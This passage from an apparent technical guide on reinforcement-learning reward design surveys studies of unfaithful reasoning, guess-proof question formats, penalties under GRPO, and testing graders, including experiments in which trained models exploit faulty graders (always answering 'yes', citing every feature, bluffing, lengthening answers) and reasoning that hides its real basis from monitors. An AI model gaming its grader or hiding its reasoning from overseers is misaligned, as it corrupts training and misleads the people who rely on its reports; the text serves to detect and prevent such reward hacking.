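Even when a trained model solves the problem, its written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. The standard method for the timetable task begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, and the models often began their answers with such a list. Alam and Rastogi checked these lists in models they had rewarded for exact schedules. Only about 2% of the lists were in the right order, while the final schedules were right on most of the test problems. The paper reports 72% of schedules right by majority vote, but only about 60% for at least one right answer in 256 attempts. These figures can't both be correct, but either is far above 2%. The models therefore usually reached the right schedule without a correctly sorted list, even though the list looks like the first step of the solution.

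Yu and colleagues found in an experiment on 40 kinds of puzzle that reasoning often lost influence over the answer during training. They also measured whether the reasoning was clear enough for someone else to use. They removed the final answer from the text and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. If the two results agreed, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. The test is lenient because reasoning may skip steps and still pass, yet sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks.

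One of those tasks was to apply a series of operations to a matrix. Accuracy improved, but the reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate matrices. Answering directly worked about as well as reasoning first only on tasks where the reasoning ended up both vague and with little influence on the answer. On the other tasks, models trained to reason first were about 18 points more accurate on average. Reasoning was more likely to influence the answer after training if it had done so before. An outcome reward may therefore preserve existing useful reasoning, but it can't be relied on to create it.

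When training rewards only a model's yes/no verdicts, people can learn less from its explanations. Suppose a security team uses such a model, and it correctly reports a flaw in a program and explains it fluently. The model has a high accuracy score, but the score measures only its verdicts, and training never compared its explanations with the actual flaws. If the team trusts the explanation, it could repair the wrong part of the program.

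The same problem affects attempts to supervise models by monitoring their reasoning. If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to write, the text may leave out the cue or default that determined the answer, and a monitor would find nothing wrong. The explanation may still be correct, since a model may recognise the answer to an easy question at once and then justify it correctly, as an experienced doctor might. But the reviewer has to check that justification against the code, the patient's record or the security policy, because neither the accuracy score nor the fluency of the text shows whether it is true.

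## Making answers harder to guess

OpenAI's advice on making tasks "guess-proof" is mostly about changing the questions rather than the grader. OpenAI suggests splitting classes into subclasses and turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and its page of use cases also recommends balancing the labels in a dataset. All three changes reduce the reward a model can get by guessing. However, subclasses can lead to disputed labels, open-ended questions can lead the grader to reject correct answers, and balanced labels can leave the model with the wrong default.

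### Subclasses and disputed labels

In the Copernicus task, a designer could split the three verdicts into 12. "Needs review" might become separate labels for a policy that is silent, vague or contradictory, and "yes" might be split by which part of the policy supports it. A blind guess would then succeed one time in 12 instead of one time in three.

Experts also find it harder to agree on finer labels. OpenAI therefore recommends a hierarchical scheme that experts in the field have settled by consensus, because inconsistent labels make the grades noisy. The signal factor $J$ gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a designer can accept. Suppose sound reasoning always reaches the right one of three verdicts, but matches the reference subclass only a share $a$ of the time because experts dispute the rest. Then

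$$J_{3} = 1 - \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad J_{12} = a - \frac{1}{12}$$

The 12 labels give a stronger signal than the three verdicts only if $a$ is above 0.75, so the designer should keep the three verdicts if experts would dispute more than a quarter of the subclass labels.

The split should also leave the labels about equally hard to get right. The vulnerability-detection reward that required the model to name the type of flaw in effect split "flawed" into many subclasses but left "safe" as one class, and the model learned to call nearly all code safe.

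### Balancing the labels

In the earlier example, "yes" was right for 60% of the Copernicus questions, "no" for 25% and "needs review" for 15%. If each answer were right equally often, a model that always answers "yes" would average 0.33 instead of 0.60. OpenAI suggests balancing the dataset or giving rare cases more weight.

Under GRPO, multiplying the reward on rare cases has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier. A designer has to show the model those questions more often or scale their updates directly. Showing them more often here means using each "no" question 2.4 times as often as each "yes" question, and each "needs review" question four times as often, which gives the model more chances to memorise them. Discarding surplus questions instead would leave only 45% of the data.

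A balanced dataset can also teach a model the wrong default for real use. Suppose "needs review" has been ruled out for a question, and the question's wording is twice as common when the verdict is "no" as when it is "yes". In the balanced dataset, "no" is right two times in three. Real customers' questions have 60 "yes" verdicts for every 25 "no" verdicts, so the odds for a question with this wording are 60 to 50 in favor of "yes".

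Even if the dataset has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model could learn, for example, that questions about encryption usually have the answer "yes", so the designer also needs to check the balance within each topic.

### Filtering out guessable questions

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which the Kimi team excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the training data. The team then asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining general questions without reasoning, and dropped every question the model guessed correctly within eight attempts. The team found that eight attempts removed most of the easily guessed questions.

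The filter needs no human labels, but it suits only questions with many possible answers. If a model guesses blindly among $k$ options, the filter keeps a question after eight attempts with probability $(1 - 1/k)^8$. That is 92% with a hundred options, 43% with ten, 10% with four and 0.4% with two. The filter would delete about 96% of the Copernicus verdicts dataset even if the model knew nothing about the policy. It also drops questions that a model answers correctly from knowledge. That loss matters little for training reasoning, but more for training a model to answer factual questions reliably.

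Filtering by difficulty removes easy questions but doesn't make the remaining answers harder to guess. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) dropped questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly, then trained a 32-billion-parameter one on the rest. Its average over seven benchmarks was 67.99%, compared with 65.84% when they trained on all the questions. But a four-option question that the small model could only guess at would pass this filter 75% of the time, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of guessing.

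### Removing the options

Akter and colleagues also tested converting multiple-choice questions, which made up about half of their 588,645 questions, to open-ended ones. They removed the options and dropped questions that make no sense without them, such as those that begin "Which of the following". They kept only open-ended questions with reference answers of at most ten words, so that a rule-based grader could check the answers.

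| Training questions | General reasoning | Mathematics | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice and open-ended | 50.52% | 68.50% | 55.66% |
| All open-ended | 51.30% | 70.80% | 56.87% |

Akter and colleagues attribute the gain of 1.21 points to less guessing, which may explain part of it. But more than half of the gain comes from the two mathematics tests, even though the mathematics training questions were open-ended in both runs. One of those tests, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so one more right answer raises the overall average by 0.36 points.

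Removing the options can also make grading less accurate. With four options and a perfect grader, $J$ is 0.75 when the alternative to knowing the answer is blind guessing. Without the options, guesses rarely succeed, so $J$ is close to the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. By this measure, conversion helps only if that share is above 75%. The rule-based graders described earlier usually met this threshold on mathematics, but in one training run on more general questions they accepted only 47% of correct answers. If the options contain strong clues, $J$ is lower before conversion, so conversion is easier to justify.

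A second experiment by Akter and colleagues shows how the harm from strict grading can outweigh other benefits. They trained one model to give only the letter of its chosen option and another to give both the letter and the option's text. The text was already in the prompt, so requiring it didn't make guessing harder, but exact match rejected answers that changed a word. The letter-only model scored 54.50% on average, and the model that also gave the text scored 53.30%.

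Conversion can also create new questions. *FEVO* (2025), a paper on training models for finance, turns one multiple-choice question into several open-ended ones, each based on a different option. Some of the new questions had no valid answer, so the researchers used rules and a model to filter those out, which left 32,000 questions. They write that the conversion eliminated reward hacking, but having more possible answers removes only the easiest way to guess. A model can still exploit errors in the grader or reach a common answer by a shortcut.

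### Adding options and improving the wrong ones

A designer who wants to keep the multiple-choice format could add more options. Guo and colleagues tested this with 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, using 8,004 for training and the rest for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and choosing the wrong ones at random. They trained two models separately on each version, then tested every trained model on all five.

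| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, mean of five tests | Qwen2-7B, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test | Qwen, mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27% | 52.44% | 63.06% | 77.61% | 46.66% | 58.86% |
| 4 | 79.95% | 56.19% | 65.46% | 72.15% | 48.57% | 59.20% |
| 6 | 79.57% | 57.87% | 66.06% | 71.17% | 49.68% | 59.08% |
| 8 | 76.76% | 58.17% | 65.89% | 67.68% | 48.37% | 57.22% |
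| 10 | 76.98% | 58.61% | 65.78% | 68.68% | 50.07% | 58.75% |

Lucky guesses do not appear to have been the main obstacle, since two-option training did not do worst everywhere. It lowered Llama's scores by about three points on average, but going beyond four options made little further difference. For Qwen, two options worked as well as ten, despite the drop in lucky guesses described earlier, from 24.1% of responses with two options to 9.5% with ten.

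Matching the number of options in training to the number in the test mattered more. The matching version was best on all five tests for Llama and on three for Qwen. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ten-option training raised its score on the ten-option test from 62.63% to 67.94%, while two-option training raised it only to 62.92%.

A bias towards certain letters probably explains part of the mismatch. When Guo and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over the letters A to J, models trained on two options still chose A and B too often, because those were the only letters they had ever been rewarded for. Poor results on ten-option questions therefore don't necessarily mean that two-option training taught worse reasoning.

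If the designer knows how many options the model will see in use, the training questions should have the same number. Otherwise, a mix of option counts is a reasonable default. Training on equal shares of all five versions gave averages of 66.02% for Llama and 58.76% for Qwen, close to the best single version for each model.

A model can write the missing answer options itself. Guo and colleagues had each model expand two-option questions to ten options, then trained it on them. On the ten-option test, this raised Llama's score from 52.44% to 56.12%, still below the 58.61% it reached with the original options. Qwen's score rose from 46.66% to 50.71%, slightly above its result with the original options. Options written by the much larger GPT-OSS-120B gave almost the same results.

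The quality of the wrong options also matters. To measure it, Guo and colleagues had a model answer each question eight times and counted how often its errors fell on each wrong option. They then built two-option questions with the most tempting wrong option, the least tempting one or a random one, and tested the trained models on ten options:

| Wrong option | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
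| Least tempting | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Most tempting | 53.22% | 46.98% |

In two-option training, avoiding obviously wrong options seems to matter more than finding the most tempting ones. Guo and colleagues conclude more broadly that strong wrong options make this training effective, but in the table the most tempting option beat a random one by less than a point, while the least tempting one lowered scores by 3.1 and 6.8 points. With the least tempting options, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every sample, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from on those questions. The models' responses also became shorter.

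Guo and colleagues then developed a procedure to strengthen the wrong options in MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions:

1. The model that will later be trained answers the question repeatedly, which shows which wrong options tempt it.
2. A second model writes replacements for those that never do.
3. Once every wrong option attracts some answers, a new candidate replaces the weakest one if it attracts more.
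4. A separate check discards candidates that mean the same as the right answer.

The last step prevents the procedure from creating false negatives. In an analysis of 5,000 questions, the second model proposed an equivalent of the right answer for 222 of them, such as "Thiamine" where the answer was "Vitamin B1". Seven rounds took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. In a sample of 200 pairs of responses, stronger options reduced the share of lucky guesses from 26.0% to 11.0% without adding any options. This drop is about as large as the one from increasing the number of options from two to ten.

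The table compares this procedure with ways of converting the same questions to open-ended ones. The figures are averages over five medical tests:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple-choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
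| Rewritten as open-ended by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Stronger wrong options | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points in the paper's introduction are over the untrained models. Over training on the original questions, the gains are 1.73 and 2.45 points. Open-ended conversion helped Llama by 1.0 to 1.5 points and didn't help Qwen. The comparison somewhat favors the multiple-choice format, because four of the five tests use it. On PubMedQA, the exception, Llama did slightly better after any of the three conversions than with stronger options, but Qwen did not.

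It's also unclear how much these gains vary between runs. Guo and colleagues report a check over three runs, but its averages for training on the original questions (39.33% and 48.59%) almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the table, so the check seems to compare the new procedure with no training at all. A separate experiment on law questions included three runs of each kind. Training with stronger options scored 2.73 points higher, but the test had only about 100 questions.

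### Asking for evidence as well as a label

If a task really has only two or three answers, a designer can leave them alone and ask for something else that a guess is unlikely to supply. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, did this for questions that give some premises and ask whether a claim is true, false or unknown. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, provides the evidence. Their method works as follows:

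1. Before training, a model translates the premises and the claim into Lean's language.
2. The model in training writes three arguments: that the claim is true, that it is false, and that the premises settle neither. The first two have space for a Lean proof. It then chooses an answer.
3. The whole response earns reward for the right answer and the required layout.
4. Each argument also earns its own reward for judging its label correctly and for agreeing with the final answer. The first two can earn more for a proof that Lean accepts.
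5. The reward for an argument affects only the text of that argument.

If the claim is true and the model guesses "true" with a proof that fails, it earns the full reward for the answer but not the rewards for proof and consistency, so a lucky guess earns less than a proved answer. Withholding all reward unless a proof succeeds would be stricter, but it can't work for "unknown". As Chen and colleagues point out, two failed proof attempts don't show that no proof exists. An answer of "unknown" can therefore be checked only against the reference label.

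The extra rewards had a modest effect on Qwen3-8B, averaged over six logic benchmarks:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no Lean translation | 80.70% |
| Untrained, with Lean translation | 90.00% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| GRPO with rewards for answer and layout | 92.70% |
| The same, plus rewards for each argument | 93.67% |
| The same, plus proof repair during the test | 96.53% |

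Rewarding the arguments added 0.97 points, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Some of that gain may come from rewarding correct judgements, not from the proofs. The translation helped far more, as did letting the model use Lean's error messages to repair its proofs during the test. These figures count all right answers, with or without a valid proof, so they don't measure how many lucky guesses the rewards prevented.

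Evidence is useful only if the grader can check it. Lean can check a proof, but not whether the translation kept the original question's meaning. In the Copernicus task, the model could quote the passage behind its verdict, and a few lines of Python could confirm that the passage occurs in the policy. That would catch invented quotations but not irrelevant ones, so the grader should also compare the passage with a reference. A model can't quote a passage to show that the policy doesn't cover a case, so "needs review" would require no evidence and could become the easy choice.

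Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this happens. Their models had to decide whether a Python function was correct. The answer "buggy" earned $r$ if it came with an input on which the function really failed, and nothing otherwise. The answer "correct" always earned $b$, because passing tests can't prove that a program has no faults. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$, then on a buggy program the honest answer earns $pr$ on average and the bluff earns $b$. Honesty pays if

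$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models had a $p$ of 0.735, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$. Across code, logic puzzles and mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Setting $r$ far too high caused the opposite error. When $r/b$ was 2, two code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training, but when it was 3, they called roughly half of the correct programs buggy.

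When either label can be supported with evidence, the designer can avoid this balancing act by rewarding only valid evidence. In the logic puzzles, a proof could show that a statement followed from the rules, and a complete list of everything derivable could show that it didn't. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid evidence, their models correctly labeled 90% to 99.5% of the statements that didn't follow.

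### Why a penalty alone changes nothing

OpenAI also suggests changing the format so that guessing is costly. As noted earlier, the deduction that many exams use has no effect under GRPO if the model must always answer. The same is true of a penalty of any size. Let $r$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with group mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. A penalty of $c$ turns each score into $(1 + c)r - c$. The new mean is $(1 + c)m - c$ and the new standard deviation is $(1 + c)s$, so the advantage is

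$$\frac{[(1+c)r - c] - [(1+c)m - c]}{(1+c)s} = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Deducting points for wrong answers, as some exams do to discourage guessing, produces the same advantages as scoring wrong answers zero. For example, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on random rewards, gives the advantages for scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 as +1, −1, +1 and −1. With three options, the usual exam penalty is half a point, so the scores become 1, −0.5, 1 and −0.5, but the advantages don't change.

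The penalty does have an effect in other set-ups, though not always the intended one. When the reward is a sum of several fields, the penalty widens the spread of the verdict scores, which gives the verdict more weight. In Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the penalty multiplies the update by $1 + c$. With the exam penalty of $1/(k-1)$, that factor is 2 for a yes/no question and 1.11 for a ten-option question, so the questions that are easiest to guess would gain the most influence.

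A designer can reduce the influence of lucky guesses on training by changing the advantage formula instead of the scores. Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every right answer the same advantage however rare it is in its group, and scales the advantages of wrong answers to balance the total. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH and evaluated it on four tests with few possible answers and four with many. SignBalance averaged 36.61% over all eight, compared with 34.24% for GRPO, but DAPO was close behind at 36.27%. Nearly all of the gain over GRPO came from the tests with few possible answers, and two of those are small. SignBalance doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from sound answers, so it reduces the influence of both when they are rare.

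### Letting the model decline to answer

A penalty starts to matter once the model may decline to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one $-c$ and "I don't know" 0. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then averages $p - (1-p)c$, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With the exam penalty of $1/(k-1)$, the threshold is $1/k$, the success rate of a blind guess, so answering is worthwhile whenever the model can do even slightly better than chance. To make the model answer only when it is at least 75% sure, the designer needs a penalty of 3.

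A grader can get the same effect without negative scores by giving 1 to a right answer, 0 to a wrong one and $b$ to "I don't know", which sets the threshold at $b$. In OpenAI's format, the formula `correct + 0.5 * declined` would set it at 50%, where `correct` is a string check for the right verdict and `declined` is a string check for a fourth verdict such as "cannot tell". The designer shouldn't use "needs review" as the fourth verdict, because it is the right answer to some questions.

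The table shows a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two that decline:

| Answer | Advantage if declining scores 0 | Advantage if declining scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Declined | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |

In the first column, declining scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the model's score but can't lower it. Kalai et al. (2025) make this argument about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. In the second column, declining scores higher than answering does on average, because only a third of the answers were right.

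But "I don't know" can become a default label. If the model starts below the threshold on most questions, training pushes it to decline them all. Every answer in a group then scores the same, and the model stops learning how to solve the questions. Declining earns a certain reward and answering an uncertain one, so the two compete in the same way as "buggy" and "correct". The same threshold held in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's set-ups, where a small model could decline grade-school mathematics problems and initially got 70% of those it answered right. They train without dividing by the standard deviation and note that standard GRPO moves the threshold, so a designer should treat the formula as a starting point.

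They also propose rewarding attempts generously at first, then reducing the reward once the model has improved. On one set of logic puzzles, this schedule kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs, whereas the same final reward without the schedule left it at most 47% honest. The equivalent for declining would be to start with a low $b$ and raise it as accuracy improves, although the evidence for the schedule comes from the puzzles.

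A model can also state how sure it is instead of choosing between answering and declining. RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, scores the answer and the stated confidence together. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$y - (q - y)^2$$

The model scores highest on average when it states its true probability of being right. On a yes/no question, a guess stated with 50% confidence scores 0.75 if right and −0.25 if wrong, while a right answer stated with full confidence scores 1. Suppose a group of eight has four sound answers stated with full confidence, and two lucky and two unlucky guesses stated with 50% confidence. The advantages are +0.73 for each sound answer, +0.24 for each lucky guess and −1.70 for each unlucky one. With an ordinary right-or-wrong score, the sound answers and the lucky guesses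 would both get +0.58.

The grader can therefore separate sound answers from lucky guesses without reading the reasoning, provided the model has learned to state low confidence when it is guessing. The grader can't detect a shortcut that usually works. A model that uses clues in the wording to pick the right option 85% of the time loses no reward by stating 85% confidence.

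## Testing a grader before and during training

A training reward can rise because the model has improved or because it has found answers that the grader wrongly accepts, and you can't tell which from the reward alone. In a simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the same training record was consistent with several different histories of how the model's true correctness changed. A designer therefore needs to test the grader on answers of known quality before training, and to compare the reward with a second, more trustworthy score during training.

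### Test answers with known grades

OpenAI recommends testing a model grader on answers that already have trusted grades, and adding difficult cases as they turn up. Its service can run a grader on a single answer before any training starts. For the Copernicus grader, a test could go as follows:

1. Someone who knows the policy collects about 100 right and 100 wrong answers and grades them by hand.
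2. The designer rewrites some of the right answers without changing their meaning.
3. The designer adds answers that take no work: an empty one, one fixed answer to every question, a random verdict, and a list of all three verdicts.
4. The untrained model answers every question with as little reasoning as its settings allow.
5. The grader scores everything, and the designer counts rejected right answers and accepted wrong answers separately.
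6. The untrained model answers each question eight times in the normal way, and the designer measures how much each sub-score varies within each group.

The false acceptance rate should be calculated over wrong answers, and the false rejection rate over right answers. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, gives an example of a misleading zero. The jsonschema validator accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, and the set contained no correct call, so the test couldn't show whether the validator would accept one.

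Suppose we count a score of 0.75 or more as acceptance, and the explanation grader rejects 8 of the 100 right answers and accepts 5 of the 100 wrong ones. The signal factor $J$ is then 0.87, with a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.94.

It also helps to break the errors down by type. Ray wrote a tool-call grader that checked only for the required fields, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the function name reduced this to 374, and checking the argument values reduced it to 187. Three more checks, for extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text, brought the number to zero. Ray notes that the grader could still accept wrong answers outside those generated cases.

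The sixth step needs a control, because some of the spread in scores may come from the grader. The designer can have GPT-4o grade one unchanged explanation eight times. If those scores vary as much as the scores of eight different explanations, the differences within a group are mostly noise, and GRPO would train on that noise.

### What the baselines score on the Copernicus task

Assume again that the right verdict is "yes" for 60% of the questions, "no" for 25% and "needs review" for 15%. Assume also that GPT-4o gives 0.5 to a stock explanation such as "Copernicus follows industry-standard security practices". Always answering "yes" with that explanation earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 under OpenAI's equal-weight sum, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 under a product. The table adds other answers with the same explanation:

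| Verdict given | Verdict score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| All three, exact match | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All three, "contains" check | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The strategy in the last row would outscore many honest models. OpenAI's example prevents this by using exact match, although its response format allows any text in the verdict field. The score of 0.5 for the stock explanation may be too high, since OpenAI's prompt gives only 0.25 to the vague claim "All data is protected with encryption". If the stock explanation also got 0.25, always answering "yes" would score 0.425 under the sum and 0.15 under the product.

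A designer should run these tests even when the result seems obvious. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), τ-bench, a test of AI agents, counts empty responses as successes on some tasks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a fixed response unrelated to the instructions achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as the judge.

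A trained model that averages 0.70 under the sum is only 0.15 above the fixed "yes". It might get 80% of the verdicts right with explanations worth 0.6, or it might still answer "yes" to everything with explanations worth 0.8. Under the product, both models average 0.48 if explanation scores don't depend on whether the verdict is right, so the designer has to look at the sub-scores to tell them apart.

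A lower baseline alone doesn't make the product a better grader. The model with 80% correct verdicts also scores lower under the product, so its lead over the fixed answer grows only from 0.15 to 0.18.

The untrained model's score when it answers with little reasoning is a more demanding baseline. If that score is 0.65, a trained model's 0.70 shows little about whether its reasoning improved.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough

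A test set measures how the grader treats fixed answers, but a model's answers change during training. Lyu and colleagues compared several ways to predict which flaws a model would exploit in 24 training runs. They scored each method on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. Exposure, which combines how often a flaw appears with how often the grader accepts it, scored 0.974. The grader's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, which is below 0.5, so models tended to exploit the more accurate graders. This is weak evidence that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covered only four graders and assigned the same accuracy to every flaw in a grader.

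The main experiment by Lyu and colleagues is evidence that a small test can miss a dangerous flaw. Of the flaws that models went on to exploit, the rarest earned reward in about 0.75% of answers at the start of training. A random sample of 100 answers would contain no example of it 47% of the time. They drew 4,000 samples from each starting model on each set of problems to measure how often the flaws appeared.

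Fixing one flaw may just expose another. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, and the model exploited a different one. So the whole test needs repeating after each fix.

Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They treat a similar decline in graders with reference answers as a hypothesis. A grader's accuracy still has some value in predicting training results. In another study they cover, model graders that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

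### Signals to follow during training

OpenAI's service logs the average reward on the training questions and on a separate validation set. In OpenAI's sample log, the two averages at the same step are 0.42 and 0.68. The training average varies from step to step because each step uses different questions. The validation average is steadier, but it comes from the same grader, so it can show that the model has memorised questions but not that it is exploiting the grader. The service keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, which may be the worst ones if the model is exploiting the grader.

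For the Copernicus task, the designer could follow these signals:

| Signal | Possible warning |
|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation scores, separately | One rises while the other stalls or falls |
| Share of each verdict | "Yes" climbs well above 60% |
| Accuracy on each verdict | Accuracy falls on "needs review" questions |
| Answer length | Explanations grow without adding relevant facts |
| Reasoning length | A sudden drop |
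| Unreadable answers and grader errors | Zeros that have nothing to do with quality |

OpenAI's log covers the sub-scores, reasoning length and errors, but the designer has to count the verdicts. Calculating accuracy separately for each verdict and then averaging the three figures is useful. Always giving the same verdict, choosing one at random and guessing in 60/25/15 proportions all produce an average of one third, so any sustained rise above that means the model is using the question.

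A change in length has several possible causes. OpenAI notes that reasoning length often changes drastically in training, and a shorter chain of thought may just be more efficient. The designer has to read some answers to identify the cause. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a model examined three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. A suspicious step was counted as the start of reward hacking only if later steps supported that conclusion.

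### Adding an oracle reward

An oracle reward is a more trustworthy score that the designer computes alongside the training reward but never trains on. At each checkpoint, an expert or a stronger model could grade new answers to questions outside the training set. OpenAI's clinical-answer experiment had no oracle reward.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends reporting the grader's score, the oracle's score, and how much the gap between them has grown since training began. If the grader's average rises from 0.62 to 0.80 while the oracle's stays at 0.58, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.22. Only the increase of 0.18 can be a result of training, because the first 0.04 was there before it started.

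When oracle grades are expensive, they are most useful for answers whose reward has risen. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the rate of reward hacking among all of a trained model's answers with the rate among those that score higher than the answers from before reinforcement learning. If the second rate is higher, a disproportionate share of the gains comes from hacking.

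### Seven faulty graders and an exact checker

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true score of an explanation. Each policy allows or blocks an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can work out exactly which features a decision depends on. The model reads the policy, the case and the decision, then writes a short explanation. The explanation's true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a sufficient reason that it cites).

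They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with each of seven kinds of faulty grader, while the exact checker scored every sample without affecting training. They also measured each grader's selection error on prepared explanations. This is how often the grader gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The selection errors in the table come from a test that they ran after this training. An earlier test, before training, had given 0.504 for the grader that checks only the decision and 0.208 for the one that checks only whether the cited features suffice. The true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs:

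| Grader used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 |
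| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency grader, the grader's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to cite nearly every feature, because a list of all the features always suffices. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became shorter in both runs, so a designer who tracked only their length would have missed the problem. For Copernicus, it would make sense to count the policy facts in each explanation as well as the words.

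The grader that checked only the decision gave full marks almost immediately because the prompt already contained the decision, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The Copernicus model has to work out its verdict, so a verdict-only grader would improve it, but only until its verdicts were right.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that graders that score too high do more damage than graders that score too low, but the difference appears only after they adjust for the share of steps that updated the model. In the table, the recall-only grader, which scored too high, and the grader that misread 15% of features, which scored too low, had almost equal selection errors and results.

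They also repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software and settings. The model always ended below its counterpart trained with the exact checker, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. In three of the ten runs, the gap was within the margin of error. A test of selection error can therefore indicate a problem without predicting its size.

### Weak and strong graders with a reference panel

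Most tasks have no exact checker. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the oracle. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in the weak condition and GPT-OSS-120B in the strong one.

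Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it:

| | Medical, weak | Medical, strong | Science, weak | Science, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrongly refused before training | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| New credits that were wrong | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

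The first two rows and the agreement rate add up to 100%, so those rows are shares of all judgements and can't go directly into the formula for $J$. A small error rate before training can be misleading, as the last row shows. The weak medical grader wrongly credited about one criterion in ten, but most of what it newly rewarded late in training was wrong. Part of that rise may come from a shortage of real improvements rather than more exploitation.

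The medical model trained with the weak grader also declined on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted a loosely related claim. Both graders made these mistakes in similar proportions, so a designer's test set should include wrong answers that test for all three.

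Even the strong grader didn't guarantee better answers. The panel models preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate, and 90.2% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something. An oracle that uses the grader's rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out, so it should make some comparisons without the rubric.

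### When the oracle is wrong

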